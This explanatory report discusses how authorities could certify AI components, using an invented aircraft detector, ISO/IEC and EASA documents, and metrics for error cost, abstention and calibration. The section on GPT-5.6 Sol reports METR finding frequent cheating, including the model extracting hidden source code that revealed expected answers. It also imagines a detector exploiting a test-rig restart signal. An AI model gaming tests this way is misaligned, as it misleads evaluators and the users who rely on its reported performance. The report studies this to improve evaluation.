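At first, ISO/IEC's guidance on measuring performance covered only classification. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 4213 sets out five steps: choose the classification task, specify metrics, carry out the evaluation, collect the outputs and generate the results. It requires evaluators to use the same test data for all the models they compare. It also defines precision, the share of positive outputs that are correct, and recall, the share of real positives that the model finds. In the invented 10,000-demand trial, the network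 correctly labelled 49 aircraft, missed one and raised 20 false alarms, so its precision was 49/69, or 71%, and its recall was 49/50, or 98%.

The next edition, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), covers the four kinds of task named in its title. ISO registered the draft on 29 May 2026, and ISO/IEC lists it in the enquiry phase, when national members comment and vote. It is due to replace the 2022 technical specification and become a full international standard. For now, the only finished edition an authority can cite is the one on classification. The new title adds recommendation, which the framework does not name separately, but still omits two of the framework's five tasks, anomaly detection and dimensionality reduction.

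Other drafts divide the work similarly. In CEN-CENELEC's document on evaluating computer vision, the choice of methods depends on the task. The document, which CEN submitted for comment in March 2026 in connection with the EU's AI Act, uses ISO/IEC 4213 for basic metrics such as precision and adds the box-matching step for object detection. For language, *Natural Language Processing* (2024), a presentation by the international committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, shows tasks as the foundation and lists separate documents for tasks, evaluation and methods. The evaluation document, ISO/IEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems*, is also in the enquiry phase.

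These documents help evaluators produce comparable scores, but a certifying authority needs more than that. CEN-CENELEC cautions that its accuracy metrics are measured at one point in time under defined test conditions and do not by themselves guarantee stable performance in every deployment.

### Six pairs of task and data type

The table gives typical choices for six pairs. Average precision, in the first row, summarises a detector's precision over a range of thresholds. Changing the threshold to reduce false alarms makes the detector miss more objects.

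| Task and data | Usual metric | Typical disturbance | Main difficulty of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in images | Average precision, after matching boxes | Poor light, rain, distant or partly hidden objects | Annotators must draw every box and may disagree about small objects |
| Transcribing speech | Word error rate | Background noise, accents, speakers who switch languages | Someone must write down every word and treat hesitations and numbers consistently |
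| Translating text | Similarity to reference translations, or human ratings | A new subject or genre, such as tweets instead of news articles | Many translations are correct, and human judgements are slow and subjective |
| Diagnosing illness from tables of patient data | Precision and recall | Missing values, changed units or codes | Specialists disagree, and patients whom nobody tested have no confirmed diagnosis |
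| Forecasting electricity demand from a time series | Mean absolute error | A failed meter, or a new tariff that changes people's habits | The correct values arrive without annotation, but only after the forecast period |
| Controlling a car's brakes from sensor streams | Time to collision, share of collisions avoided | Slippery roads, delayed or missing sensor signals | No single action is correct, so the evaluator must judge the outcome |

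The choice of metrics depends mostly on the task, while the disturbances that matter depend mostly on the type of data. LNE used the same metrics (precision, recall and a combination of the two) to evaluate the recognition of weeds in a field, people near logistics robots and aircraft movement patterns in radar data. Bright sun, however, might spoil an image of a weed but would hardly affect a radar.

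Control differs from the other five tasks because the component's output changes its later inputs. A recording of a car that braked late does not show what the camera would have seen if the car had braked earlier. The evaluator therefore has to let the component act, on a track or in a simulator.

### An evaluation plan for the aircraft detector

The aircraft detector only issues warnings, so recordings are enough to evaluate its labels. The following plan is invented and uses LNE's five items.

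| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | **Input:** unprocessed video from the forward-facing camera. **Output:** "traffic" or "clear" for each ten-second stretch, at most one second after the stretch ends. **Correct output:** "traffic" if another aircraft was within 3 km in the camera's field of view at any time during the stretch, unless cloud hid it throughout. Gliders, helicopters and balloons count as aircraft; birds do not. |
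| Characteristics | Frequency of misses, frequency of false alarms, delay, and the effect of haze and low sun on all three |
| Metrics | **Miss rate:** missed "traffic" stretches divided by all "traffic" stretches. **False alarm rate:** false alarms per flight hour. **Late rate:** late or absent labels divided by all stretches. A late or absent label on a "traffic" stretch also counts as a miss. |
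| Test data | **Ordinary flights:** 200 hours in all four seasons, within the operational design domain. **Staged encounters:** 1,000 "traffic" stretches with several types of aircraft. **Ground truth:** position loggers in the staged encounters, and transponder signals on ordinary flights. Two annotators check all the video and a third settles disagreements. No development team sees any of the data beforehand. |
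| Tools | A test rig that plays the video at its original speed into the onboard computer, a log of each label and its time, and one scoring program for all versions |

The evaluator can apply this plan unchanged to the network, the tree ensemble and the hand-written rules. The input has to be the unprocessed video because two of the teams use a separate program to find spots. If the evaluator supplied measurements instead, the network could not use them, and the evaluation would not count errors by the spot-finding program. The time limit is also the same for all three versions.

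The plan uses only labels because all three versions output them. The network could also output a score, and the ensemble could output how many of its 300 trees voted for "traffic", but the rule-based version has no natural equivalent. Requiring such a number would mean altering that version before testing it.

At the earlier rate of one aircraft in 200 demands, only about 360 of the 72,000 stretches in 200 hours of ordinary flight contain traffic. The staged encounters provide more aircraft, but in an artificial mix. Suppose gliders make up half of the staged encounters but only 10% of aircraft in actual use, and a version misses 6% of gliders and 1% of powered aircraft. Its raw miss rate in the staged encounters is 3.5%. Weighted by actual use, the rate is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%, which would meet a limit of 2%. The evaluator should therefore report a separate miss rate for each aircraft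 type.

Disputed stretches stay in the test set. The evaluator scores them with the third annotator's label and also reports the results without them, so the authority can see how much the results depend on uncertain ground truth.

Running every version on the same recordings also makes comparisons more precise. Most aircraft are easy for all three versions, so comparing two versions depends on the aircraft that only one of them misses. Suppose the rules miss 20 aircraft that the network detects, and the network misses 6 that the rules detect. McNemar's test, one of the significance tests in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 4213, gives (20 − 6)² / (20 + 6) ≈ 7.5. If the two versions were equally good and the cases independent, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. Stretches from the same encounter are not independent, so the evaluator should count each encounter once.

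If a fourth team built a detector that used radar, the evaluator could keep the labels, the metrics and most of the scoring program. The evaluator would need new recordings, with radar and camera running on the same flights, and would replace low sun with ground echoes in the conditions to vary. The rule about clouds would also need to change, because radar can detect an aircraft that a camera cannot see.

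## Whether guidelines should follow the task or the model family

One evaluation plan serves all three versions of the invented aircraft detector, so an authority could organise its guidelines by task, with one chapter for each pair of task and data type, such as detecting aircraft in video. It could instead write one chapter for each model family, such as neural networks. The choice affects what developers have to show and what happens when someone submits a design that fits no chapter.

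### The argument for task and data type

The case for organising guidelines by task and data type has four premises:

- A certificate is a claim about a component's behaviour in a stated use.
- The inputs, the outputs and the cost of each error define acceptable behaviour in that use, and none of them names a model family.
- Authorities and buyers need to compare rival designs for the same job.
- Model families merge and replace one another faster than authorities revise guidelines.

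In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) advises other regulators to start with how a system will be used. It suggests asking which task the system supports, which decisions it may influence, what the limits of its domain are and what it should not be used for. It recommends settling these points, along with the human role and the available evidence, before discussing detailed approval routes. An authority could ask all three detector teams these questions.

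The usual way of measuring performance on a task doesn't refer to a model family either. Hernández-Orallo (2016) averages a system's scores over the problems it may face, weighted by how likely each one is, in *AI Evaluation*. If a failure scores 1 and a success 0, this average is the probability of failure on demand, p = Σ qᵢ fᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability of problem i and fᵢ is the system's score on it. The calculation needs no information about the system beyond its responses to the problems.

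The score can also weight each error by the harm it does, which depends on how the component is used and not on its model family. In the 10,000-demand trial, the network missed one aircraft and raised 20 false alarms. If a miss is as harmful as 100 false alarms, the weighted total is 120. If the same detector only counted passing aircraft for a traffic survey, a miss and a false alarm might each count as one, for a total of 21.

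Detectors are difficult to compare if each model family has its own guideline. Suppose the network's team submits a proof that, for 95% of test images, small changes to the pixels never alter the label. The ensemble's team submits its error rate on held-out measurements, and the third team submits a trace from each line of code to a requirement. Each submission might satisfy its family's guideline, but a buyer couldn't tell which detector misses the fewest aircraft.

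EASA's timetable gives some support to the premise about speed. It proposed its first concept paper on machine learning in 2021 and did not propose guidance on reinforcement learning or symbolic AI until 2026. Pilots, by contrast, were looking out for other aircraft long before anyone built a computer to do it. Standards for tasks can also be slow to develop, as ISO/IEC's gradual move beyond classification shows. But a finished standard for a task still applies when a new model family appears, which may not be true of a standard written for a particular family.

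### Objections to relying on behaviour

Observing behaviour may not provide enough evidence for a certificate, even if the certificate is a claim about behaviour. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite test set can certify correctness across an entire input space, which may be very large. EASA's objectives call for stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain, including rare combinations of conditions. This problem led researchers to develop formal verification for neural networks. Reluplex, the first solver of its type built for deep networks, proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such a solver works on the network's weights, so the evidence it produces depends on the model family.

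The property it proves, however, is still about inputs and outputs. ISO's (2023) standard on formal methods for neural networks describes three steps. The evaluator writes a mathematical model of the system, states a requirement in mathematical terms, and applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. For any image classifier, for example, an evaluator could require that changing any single pixel not change the label. The model family determines how to write the mathematical model and which method can handle it, so the objection applies to how the evaluator gathers evidence but not to the claim that the evidence supports.

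According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers a system unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. The association also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system. The transparency requirement isn't specific to a model family, but of the three detectors, only the hand-written rules would clearly meet it.

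The association is partly concerned with what happens after a failure, when people need to examine the system and improve it, and a low failure rate doesn't help with that. Hernández-Orallo calls evaluation by inspecting a program "white-box" and considers it powerful, but he expects it to become difficult or impossible as systems grow more complex. Organising guidelines by task doesn't commit an authority to accepting black boxes, because a guideline could still require that investigators be able to find the cause of a miss. If the network's team couldn't show this, the authority could refuse the network.

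### Different families fail differently

Another objection is that a description of inputs, outputs and costs leaves out how a component is likely to fail. EASA states that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". An evaluator who knows the model family and the training data has a better idea where to look for failures.

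A decision tree, for example, compares each measurement with fixed thresholds. Once a spot exceeds the highest size threshold, any further increase in size doesn't change the tree's answer. If the largest spots in the training data were all insects on the lens, the ensemble might label every larger spot "clear", including one caused by a very close aircraft. A network might instead react to an unfamiliar pattern of camera noise, and the hand-written rules miss aircraft that cross the frame quickly.

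Suppose an evaluator collects 100 difficult clips for each of these weaknesses, all with an aircraft in view, and counts the misses:

| Type of clip | Neural network | Tree ensemble | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar camera noise | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Spots larger than any in the training data | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| Aircraft that cross the frame quickly | 3 | 4 | 70 |

An evaluator who used only the noisy clips, because a guideline on neural networks recommended them, would conclude that the rules are the safest version. Running all the clips on all the versions avoids this mistake. Knowledge of model families improves the choice of test conditions, as Avrin argued, but a miss counts the same whatever caused it. As with any debug testing, the totals don't estimate the miss rate in flight. Pooling known weaknesses doesn't protect against a new family that fails in a new way, but a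 guideline organised by family would have no chapter for that family.

Some kinds of evidence are available only for some model families. Only the third team can trace its code to requirements. If the authority accepted only evidence that every family can supply, it would have to ignore the trace. If it required the trace, it would exclude the other two detectors before testing them. To compare the designs, the authority needs the same claim and some of the same tests for each, but it can still accept additional evidence from one team. It then has the harder task of deciding how much that evidence is worth.

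### How EASA divides its guidance

EASA's documents set their scope partly by technique and partly by the relationship between the system and its users. Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to a decision. At Level 1, AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can decide or act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

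| Document | Techniques | Levels of human role |
|---|---|---|
| First concept paper, proposed in 2021 | Machine learning, divided by type of learning | 1 |
| Concept paper, Issue 2, March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | 1 and 2 |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds 3 |

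The NPA contains the proposed rules, while the concept papers are guidance. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA plans to extend the NPA's framework to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based technologies, hybrids and generative AI. A second NPA is to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

All three invented detectors would be at Level 1, because they warn a pilot who then decides what to do, but they would not all come under the same guidance. The network and the tree ensemble use supervised learning, so the NPA covers them. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on Proposed Issue 03, explains that EASA distinguishes symbolic AI, in which a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from a knowledge base, from traditional programs, in which people write every rule into the code and can trace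 it. The third team's detector is a traditional program, so the ordinary software standard would apply. If the team moved the same rules into a knowledge base and added a reasoning engine, the detector might become symbolic AI, even if it gave the same label for every video.

Descriptions of the NPA reflect this mixture. Halldale quotes the regulatory affairs team at CAE, a pilot training company, as calling the requirements "technology-independent". The team also says that the proposal explains the different learning approaches and sets out the assurance each needs. EASA told Halldale that it classifies systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as a further criterion.

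Some of EASA's rules depend on neither the task nor the model family. For AI-based tools that aviation organisations use, EASA proposes that the assurance effort should depend on how far people rely on the output. A program that examines aircraft parts for cracks may not need qualification if inspectors independently check every part. It does need qualification if they check only the parts it flags, because they then rely on it for the rest. EASA also told Halldale that it would not currently permit systems that keep learning during certified operations. This rule applies to networks, tree ensembles and probabilistic models alike, and any of them could comply by staying unchanged during operation.

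### ISO/IEC 24029 and neural networks

The title of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, names a model family, but much of the content is organised by task and data type. The first part, an overview of methods (ISO, 2021), lists separate performance measures for classification and for interpolation, which estimates values between known points. The second part, on formal methods (ISO, 2023), discusses the applicability of those methods by network architecture and type of input data.

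The third part, on statistical methods, is still a draft in ISO's enquiry phase. The December 2025 text (ISO, 2025) uses the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Noise from a poor microphone and rare words borrowed from English test its robustness within the intended domain, while Austrian German tests it outside that domain. If the intended users are half men and half women, a group that is 80% male can produce a different result even though every voice is of a familiar type. An evaluator could run all these tests on a recogniser from any model family.

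Parts of the draft suit neural networks better than other learned components. It covers changes in numerical precision when developers move a network to different hardware, which could slightly alter millions of calculations. It also includes curvature analysis, which suits functions that change smoothly. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps, so it has no useful curvature to measure. The draft's basic measure, the drop in performance when conditions change, works for both networks and tree ensembles.

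The series would therefore be more widely useful if it separated its general tests from the methods that need a network. A specialised standard helps network developers by giving them precise terms and a list of suitable tools in one place. However, the ensemble's team could also use many of the tests, even though the document doesn't apply to its detector.

### A neural-symbolic hybrid

A fourth team might combine a network with a symbolic reasoner. The network finds objects in the video and estimates their distance, and the reasoner decides whether they are traffic. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* puts neuro-symbolic reasoning in EASA's hybrid category. Five basic families allow 26 combinations of two or more, so a separate chapter for each would be impractical, and a single chapter on all hybrids would have to be very general.

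The authority could instead apply the network guideline to the network and the symbolic guideline to the reasoner, but this could miss failures that occur between them. Suppose the specification allows the network's distance estimates to be wrong by up to 20%. The reasoner discards any object that seems to approach faster than 150 metres per second, because no light aircraft in the area flies that fast. An aircraft is 1,000 metres away and, one second later, 950 metres away. The network estimates 1,100 and then 855 metres, so each error is only 10%, but the apparent speed is 245 metres per second. The reasoner follows its rule and discards the aircraft, so the detector misses it even though both parts met their requirements.

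The task-based evaluation plan would count this miss without showing its cause, so the developers would still need to test the two parts and the connection between them. Proposed Issue 03 offers a partial solution. According to mefby, it defines an "AI constituent" that can contain one or more components but fits into the rest of the aircraft's development process like an ordinary part. An authority could then set requirements for the constituent as a whole and ask for different evidence about its contents.

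### General-purpose models and capabilities

Guidelines organised by task are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developers don't fix the task in advance. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluators cannot test every task such a model might receive, since users can combine tasks freely, for example by asking it to solve an equation in the form of a Latin poem. The number of test cases needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary.

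Hernández-Orallo recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. Burden similarly distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, which is an underlying property that explains its results. For a maze-solving system, a performance result might be that it solved 80% of the test, and a capability result might be the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve.

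If a system solves every maze up to 20 by 20 squares and none that are larger, it scores 80% on a test where 80% of the mazes are within that size and 30% on a test where 30% are, even though its capability is the same. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) also names dependence on one distribution of test items as a limitation of benchmarks.

Capability results could support a claim about a particular use if they show how success varies with difficulty. The evaluator can then weight the failure rates by the share of demands at each difficulty, as in the haze example. Suppose a language model summarises 99% of short maintenance reports correctly but only 90% of long ones. If 30% of an airline's reports are long, its failure rate would be 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. The evaluator could use the same measurements to calculate a rate of 1.45% for an airline with only 5% long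 reports.

This works only if length is what makes a report difficult. If unusual abbreviations matter more, the estimate could be wrong for both airlines. Burden accepts that capabilities are harder to measure than performance, because evaluators have to infer them from task results and show that the tests measure what they are meant to measure. He gives the example of a dog that scores zero on an intelligence test written for people, partly because it can't read. Similarly, a test that measures planning ability in one kind of AI system might measure something else in another. Model families therefore matter for deciding whether a capability test is valid, even though the capability is defined by behaviour.

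Authorities can avoid much of this difficulty by certifying a general-purpose model for only one defined use. Mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 includes large language models but excludes artificial general intelligence, which "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". An airline's maintenance summariser would then have its own task and operational profile, whatever else the underlying model could do. That certification would not cover a second use, so the airline would need new evidence before using the same model to answer pilots' questions.

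### GPT-5.6 Sol and the definition of failure

Guidelines organised by task also need an agreed definition of failure, as an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested the model on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run.

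METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
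|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, along with the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

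The right scoring rule depends on the claim. If a customer wants working software, a program that passes the tests only by revealing their answers is a failure. If an authority wants to know the most a model could do, counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate it, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

The same question could arise with the aircraft detector. Suppose the test rig restarts the video before every staged encounter, and the network learns to output "traffic" after a restart. It would give the correct label without detecting the aircraft, and would fail in flight. The evaluator should remove the restart signal and repeat the test, and should decide beforehand how to score a version that uses such a clue. Developers could also write rules by hand that use the restart signal, so the definition of failure doesn't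 need to mention a model family.

### Claims by task, evidence by family

A compromise is to state the claims by task and collect the evidence partly by family. The main part of a guideline would define the inputs, correct outputs, failures, conditions and limits for a task. Annexes on model families would list acceptable methods and known weaknesses. For the detector, this might look as follows:

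| Claim | Neural network | Tree ensemble | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses at most 2% of aircraft | Shared test recordings | Shared test recordings | Shared test recordings |
| A slight change in brightness never alters the label | A formal proof for the network | Analysis of the spot-finding program and the trees' thresholds | Analysis of the spot-finding program and the written conditions |
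| It uses no irrelevant clues, such as the type of camera | Data records, plus tests with cameras swapped | Inspection of the measurements used, plus the same tests | A trace from code to requirements, plus the same tests |

The UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, has consulted on a special condition that works in a similar way. The specifications for small aeroplanes include two general paragraphs that apply to equipment of any kind and concern whether it performs its intended function and how unlikely its failures must be. In its consultation document, the CAA judges these paragraphs inadequate for machine learning and adds a condition for that technique.

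The compromise allows evidence to vary by model family while keeping designs comparable. The task requirements can be understood without the family annexes. For example, the claim that a detector misses at most 2% of aircraft makes sense without an annex on neural networks. The annexes, however, depend on the task requirements, because a proof that a network is stable under small changes has little value to an authority until someone states which changes occur in use and which outputs matter.

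Under this approach, the authority has to judge when different kinds of evidence are equally strong. For example, the proof for the network might cover brightness changes of up to 2%, while the analysis of the rules covers changes of up to 10%. The authority should set the required range in the claim, so that an easier annex doesn't give one team an advantage. The proof for the network might still be inconclusive, and the authority would then have to decide whether a large number of tests could replace it.

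New model families would also appear before anyone had written an annex for them. An authority could refuse them until an annex was ready, or it could rely on the shared tests and admit them only to uses where failures have minor effects. The second policy would let authorities gain experience with a new family without treating missing evidence as favourable. EASA is taking a similar approach to AI as a whole. It told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical the functions of AI systems may be.

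## Metrics of error, confidence and abstention that apply to any model

A guideline organised by task needs metrics that work for every design. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, advise evaluators to choose metrics based only on the task, before thinking about models. However, an evaluator can compute a metric only from what the component outputs. Some metrics need a probability, but the hand-written version of the aircraft detector outputs only "traffic" or "clear".

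A metric applies equally to different model families only if they share an output interface, the form of output that a component gives an evaluator.

| Output interface | Metrics it allows | Invented detectors that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Expected cost | All three |
| Label or abstention | Answer rate, error among the answers | The rules, if the team adds an "unsure" output; the others, with a threshold on their scores |
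| Probability | Brier score, calibration error | The network and the ensemble, if their outputs can pass as probabilities |
| Any score | Risk-coverage curve, conformal prediction | The network, and the ensemble through its 300 votes |

An evaluator can turn a score into a label, for instance by counting everything above 0.5 as "traffic", but can't recover the score from the label. The earlier evaluation plan compares labels, which is fair to all three detectors but ignores information that the network and the ensemble could supply.

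### Labels and the cost of each error

If a component outputs only labels, an evaluator can assign a cost to each combination of correct label y and output label d, then average over N demands:

Expected cost = (1/N) Σ C(yᵢ, dᵢ)

The ordinary error rate is the special case of expected cost where every error costs 1. Ferrer and colleagues recommend expected cost for all classification tasks. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), NIST uses it in its regular speech evaluations, and evaluators should normally set the costs with experts in the task.

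Suppose that in the 10,000-demand trial the tree ensemble misses three aircraft and raises five false alarms, while the network misses one and raises 20. If all errors count equally, the ensemble has the lower total, 8 against 21. If a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the network has the lower total, 120 against 305. The totals are equal when a miss counts as much as 7.5 false alarms, since 1 × 7.5 + 20 = 3 × 7.5 + 5. The authority can therefore choose between these two detectors without agreeing on an exact weight, as long as it can decide whether a miss is more than 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

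Ferrer and colleagues also recommend dividing a system's cost by that of the best system that ignores its input. If a miss costs 100, always outputting "clear" costs 50 × 100 = 5,000 over the trial, and always outputting "traffic" costs 9,950. The network's normalised cost is therefore 120/5,000, or 0.024. A value of 1 would mean that the network did no better than a system that ignores the camera. If misses and false alarms cost the same, always outputting "clear" costs 50, and the network's normalised cost rises to 0.42.

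They advise against two popular alternatives. The first is the F-score, which combines precision and recall into one number, and which a well-chosen expected cost can replace. The second is any metric that averages over thresholds or sets the threshold on the test data, such as the area under the ROC curve, which plots detections against false alarms. A pilot gets a detector with one threshold, which the developers had to choose without seeing the test data, and any errors caused by a poor choice are part of the detector's performance.

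### Labels with abstentions

Evaluating a component that may abstain requires at least two metrics. The answer rate a is the share of demands it answers, and the selective risk r is the share of those answers that are wrong. Selective risk alone is easy to manipulate, because a component can lower it by answering only the easiest demands.

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, combine the two numbers by giving abstention a cost γ, an approach they trace to a 1957 paper on character recognition. If a wrong answer costs 1, then

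Expected cost = a × r + γ × (1 − a)

A component with trustworthy confidence should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds γ.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead uses the utility [(1 − τ)C − τE]/N, where C is the number of correct answers, E is the number of errors and τ is the required success rate. Always abstaining scores zero, and a component scores above zero only if a fraction greater than τ of its answers are correct. This utility ranks components in the same order as the cost formula with γ = 1 − τ, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of presentation.

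### A network that always answers and rules that abstain

Suppose the third team adds an "unsure" output to its rules, and the evaluator runs a harder set of 10,000 demands. The network answers all of them and is wrong on 2%, or 200 demands. On the 80% where it is most confident, it is wrong on 0.5%, or 40 out of 8,000. The rules answer 80% of the demands and are wrong on 0.3% of those, or 24 out of 8,000.

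The rules look nearly seven times as good as the network if the evaluator compares only the error among answers. They still lead if the network abstains on its least confident 20%, but by much less. In both cases, 2,000 demands are left without an answer. Those stretches of flight need a fallback, such as the pilot looking out of the window or another device taking over. The table shows total errors for fallbacks of different quality.

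| What happens to the unanswered demands | Rules | Network answering everything | Network answering 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody counts them | 24 | 200 | 40 |
| A fallback gets 5% of them wrong | 124 | 200 | 140 |
| A fallback gets 10% of them wrong | 224 | 200 | 240 |

The rules do better than the network that always answers only if the fallback is wrong on less than 8.8% of the inputs the rules abstain on, because (200 − 24)/2,000 = 8.8%. In the cost formula, the rules do better if an abstention counts for less than 0.088 of an error. The network should abstain on its least confident 20% only if the fallback is wrong on less than 8% of those inputs, because the network is wrong on 8% of them (160 out of 2,000).

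The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the fallback is equally good on both sets of unanswered demands, but the rules and the network may abstain on different ones. The rules' total is 16 errors lower than the abstaining network's, so the order would reverse if the fallback's error rate were more than 0.8 percentage points lower on the demands that the network leaves unanswered. The second assumption is that all errors count equally. If the display shows nothing when the detector is unsure, and pilots read this as "clear", every aircraft in the unanswered demands becomes a miss. How pilots respond to an "unsure" signal has to be measured separately.

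The network could also serve as the fallback for the rules. If the rules abstain on exactly the demands where the network is least confident, the combination makes 24 + 160 = 184 errors. If all 200 of the network's errors fall where the rules abstain, the combination makes 224, which is worse than the network alone. If none do, it makes 24. The summary figures are the same in all three cases, so the evaluator needs each version's result on each demand.

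### Averaging over every threshold

For a component with a score, an evaluator can move the abstention threshold and plot selective risk against answer rate. The network's risk-coverage curve passes through a risk of 0.5% at an answer rate of 80% and 2% at 100%. The rules provide only one point, 0.3% at 80%, which lies below the network's curve.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, or AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that AURC gives too much weight to the few errors made with the highest confidence. Those errors count at every answer rate, and at low rates they make up a large share of the few answers given. In a test with 1,000 demands, an error ranked first by confidence adds about 11 times as much to the area as one ranked in the middle.

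Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors by all demands instead of only the answered ones. The new area, AUGRC, is the share of demands answered wrongly, averaged over all answer rates. An error at the top of the confidence ranking counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. When they ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, AURC gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had incorrect labels, so AURC may partly measure annotators' mistakes.

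An authority could reasonably give confident errors extra weight, since nobody checks them, but it would do better to set that weight through explicit penalties than to let the shape of a curve determine it. Traub and colleagues intend areas under curves for comparing methods during research and recommend selective risk for a specific application with a fixed threshold. The detector on an aeroplane has a fixed threshold, so the authority needs the results at that threshold. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) notes that abstaining on a large share of inputs is impractical. Its tests on text in several languages therefore cover abstention rates of 1–15%, where the classifiers improved consistently but no scoring method was clearly best.

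### Probabilities and the faults of binning

If a component outputs a probability pᵢ of traffic, and yᵢ is 1 when there is traffic and 0 otherwise, the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a component gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The usual estimate sorts the demands into bins by their stated probability, then compares the average stated probability p̄ in each bin b with the actual frequency of traffic ȳ:

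ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − p̄_b|

where n_b is the number of demands in the bin. The two metrics can disagree about which detector is better. The useless detector from earlier, which reports a 0.5% chance of traffic on every demand, has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.0050. Suppose another reports 80% on 60 demands, 46 of which contain aircraft, and 0.1% on the other 9,940, which contain the remaining four. Its ECE is worse, at about 0.0008, but its Brier score is much better, at about 0.0015.

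Binning can also hide errors, because errors in the same bin can cancel. Suppose a bin runs from 0 to 20%. Half of its demands have a stated probability of 5% but contain traffic 15% of the time, and the other half have a stated probability of 15% but contain traffic 5% of the time. The average stated probability and the actual frequency of traffic are both 10%, so the estimated error is zero although every probability is wrong by 10 points. Narrower bins would reveal this, but they contain fewer demands and give noisier estimates. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this trade-off and reports that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. For the aircraft detector, ten bins of equal width would put nearly all the demands in the first bin. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) notes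 that bins with equal numbers of cases are also difficult to use when most outputs are close to 0 or 1, because the bin edges nearly coincide.

No choice of bins fully solves the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE for every possible distribution. If a model's outputs include a range around 50%, some distribution makes the method's average estimate wrong by at least 0.125, however large the sample. A guarantee therefore has to assume something about how smoothly the calibration error varies with the output.

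Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, has no bins. The evaluator sorts the demands by stated probability, calculates yᵢ − pᵢ for each one, multiplies each difference by the next in the list, and divides the sum of the products by the number of demands. For a calibrated model, positive and negative products tend to cancel, so the result should be close to zero. If a model is overconfident in some range, neighbouring differences there tend to have the same sign, which makes their products positive. On average the result never exceeds the true squared calibration error, but it can fall far below it if the error fluctuates erratically. The basic definition assumes that no two outputs are equal. The ensemble violates this assumption because 300 trees allow only 301 vote shares, but Chatterjee and Barber extend the method to ties.

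Other replacements also have drawbacks. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes test-based calibration error as suitable when one class is rare, as aircraft are here, but complicated to define and slower to compute. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted correction to the model's outputs. For absolute errors, the estimate is exact as long as the correction always moves the output in the right direction, even if the size of the correction is inexact.

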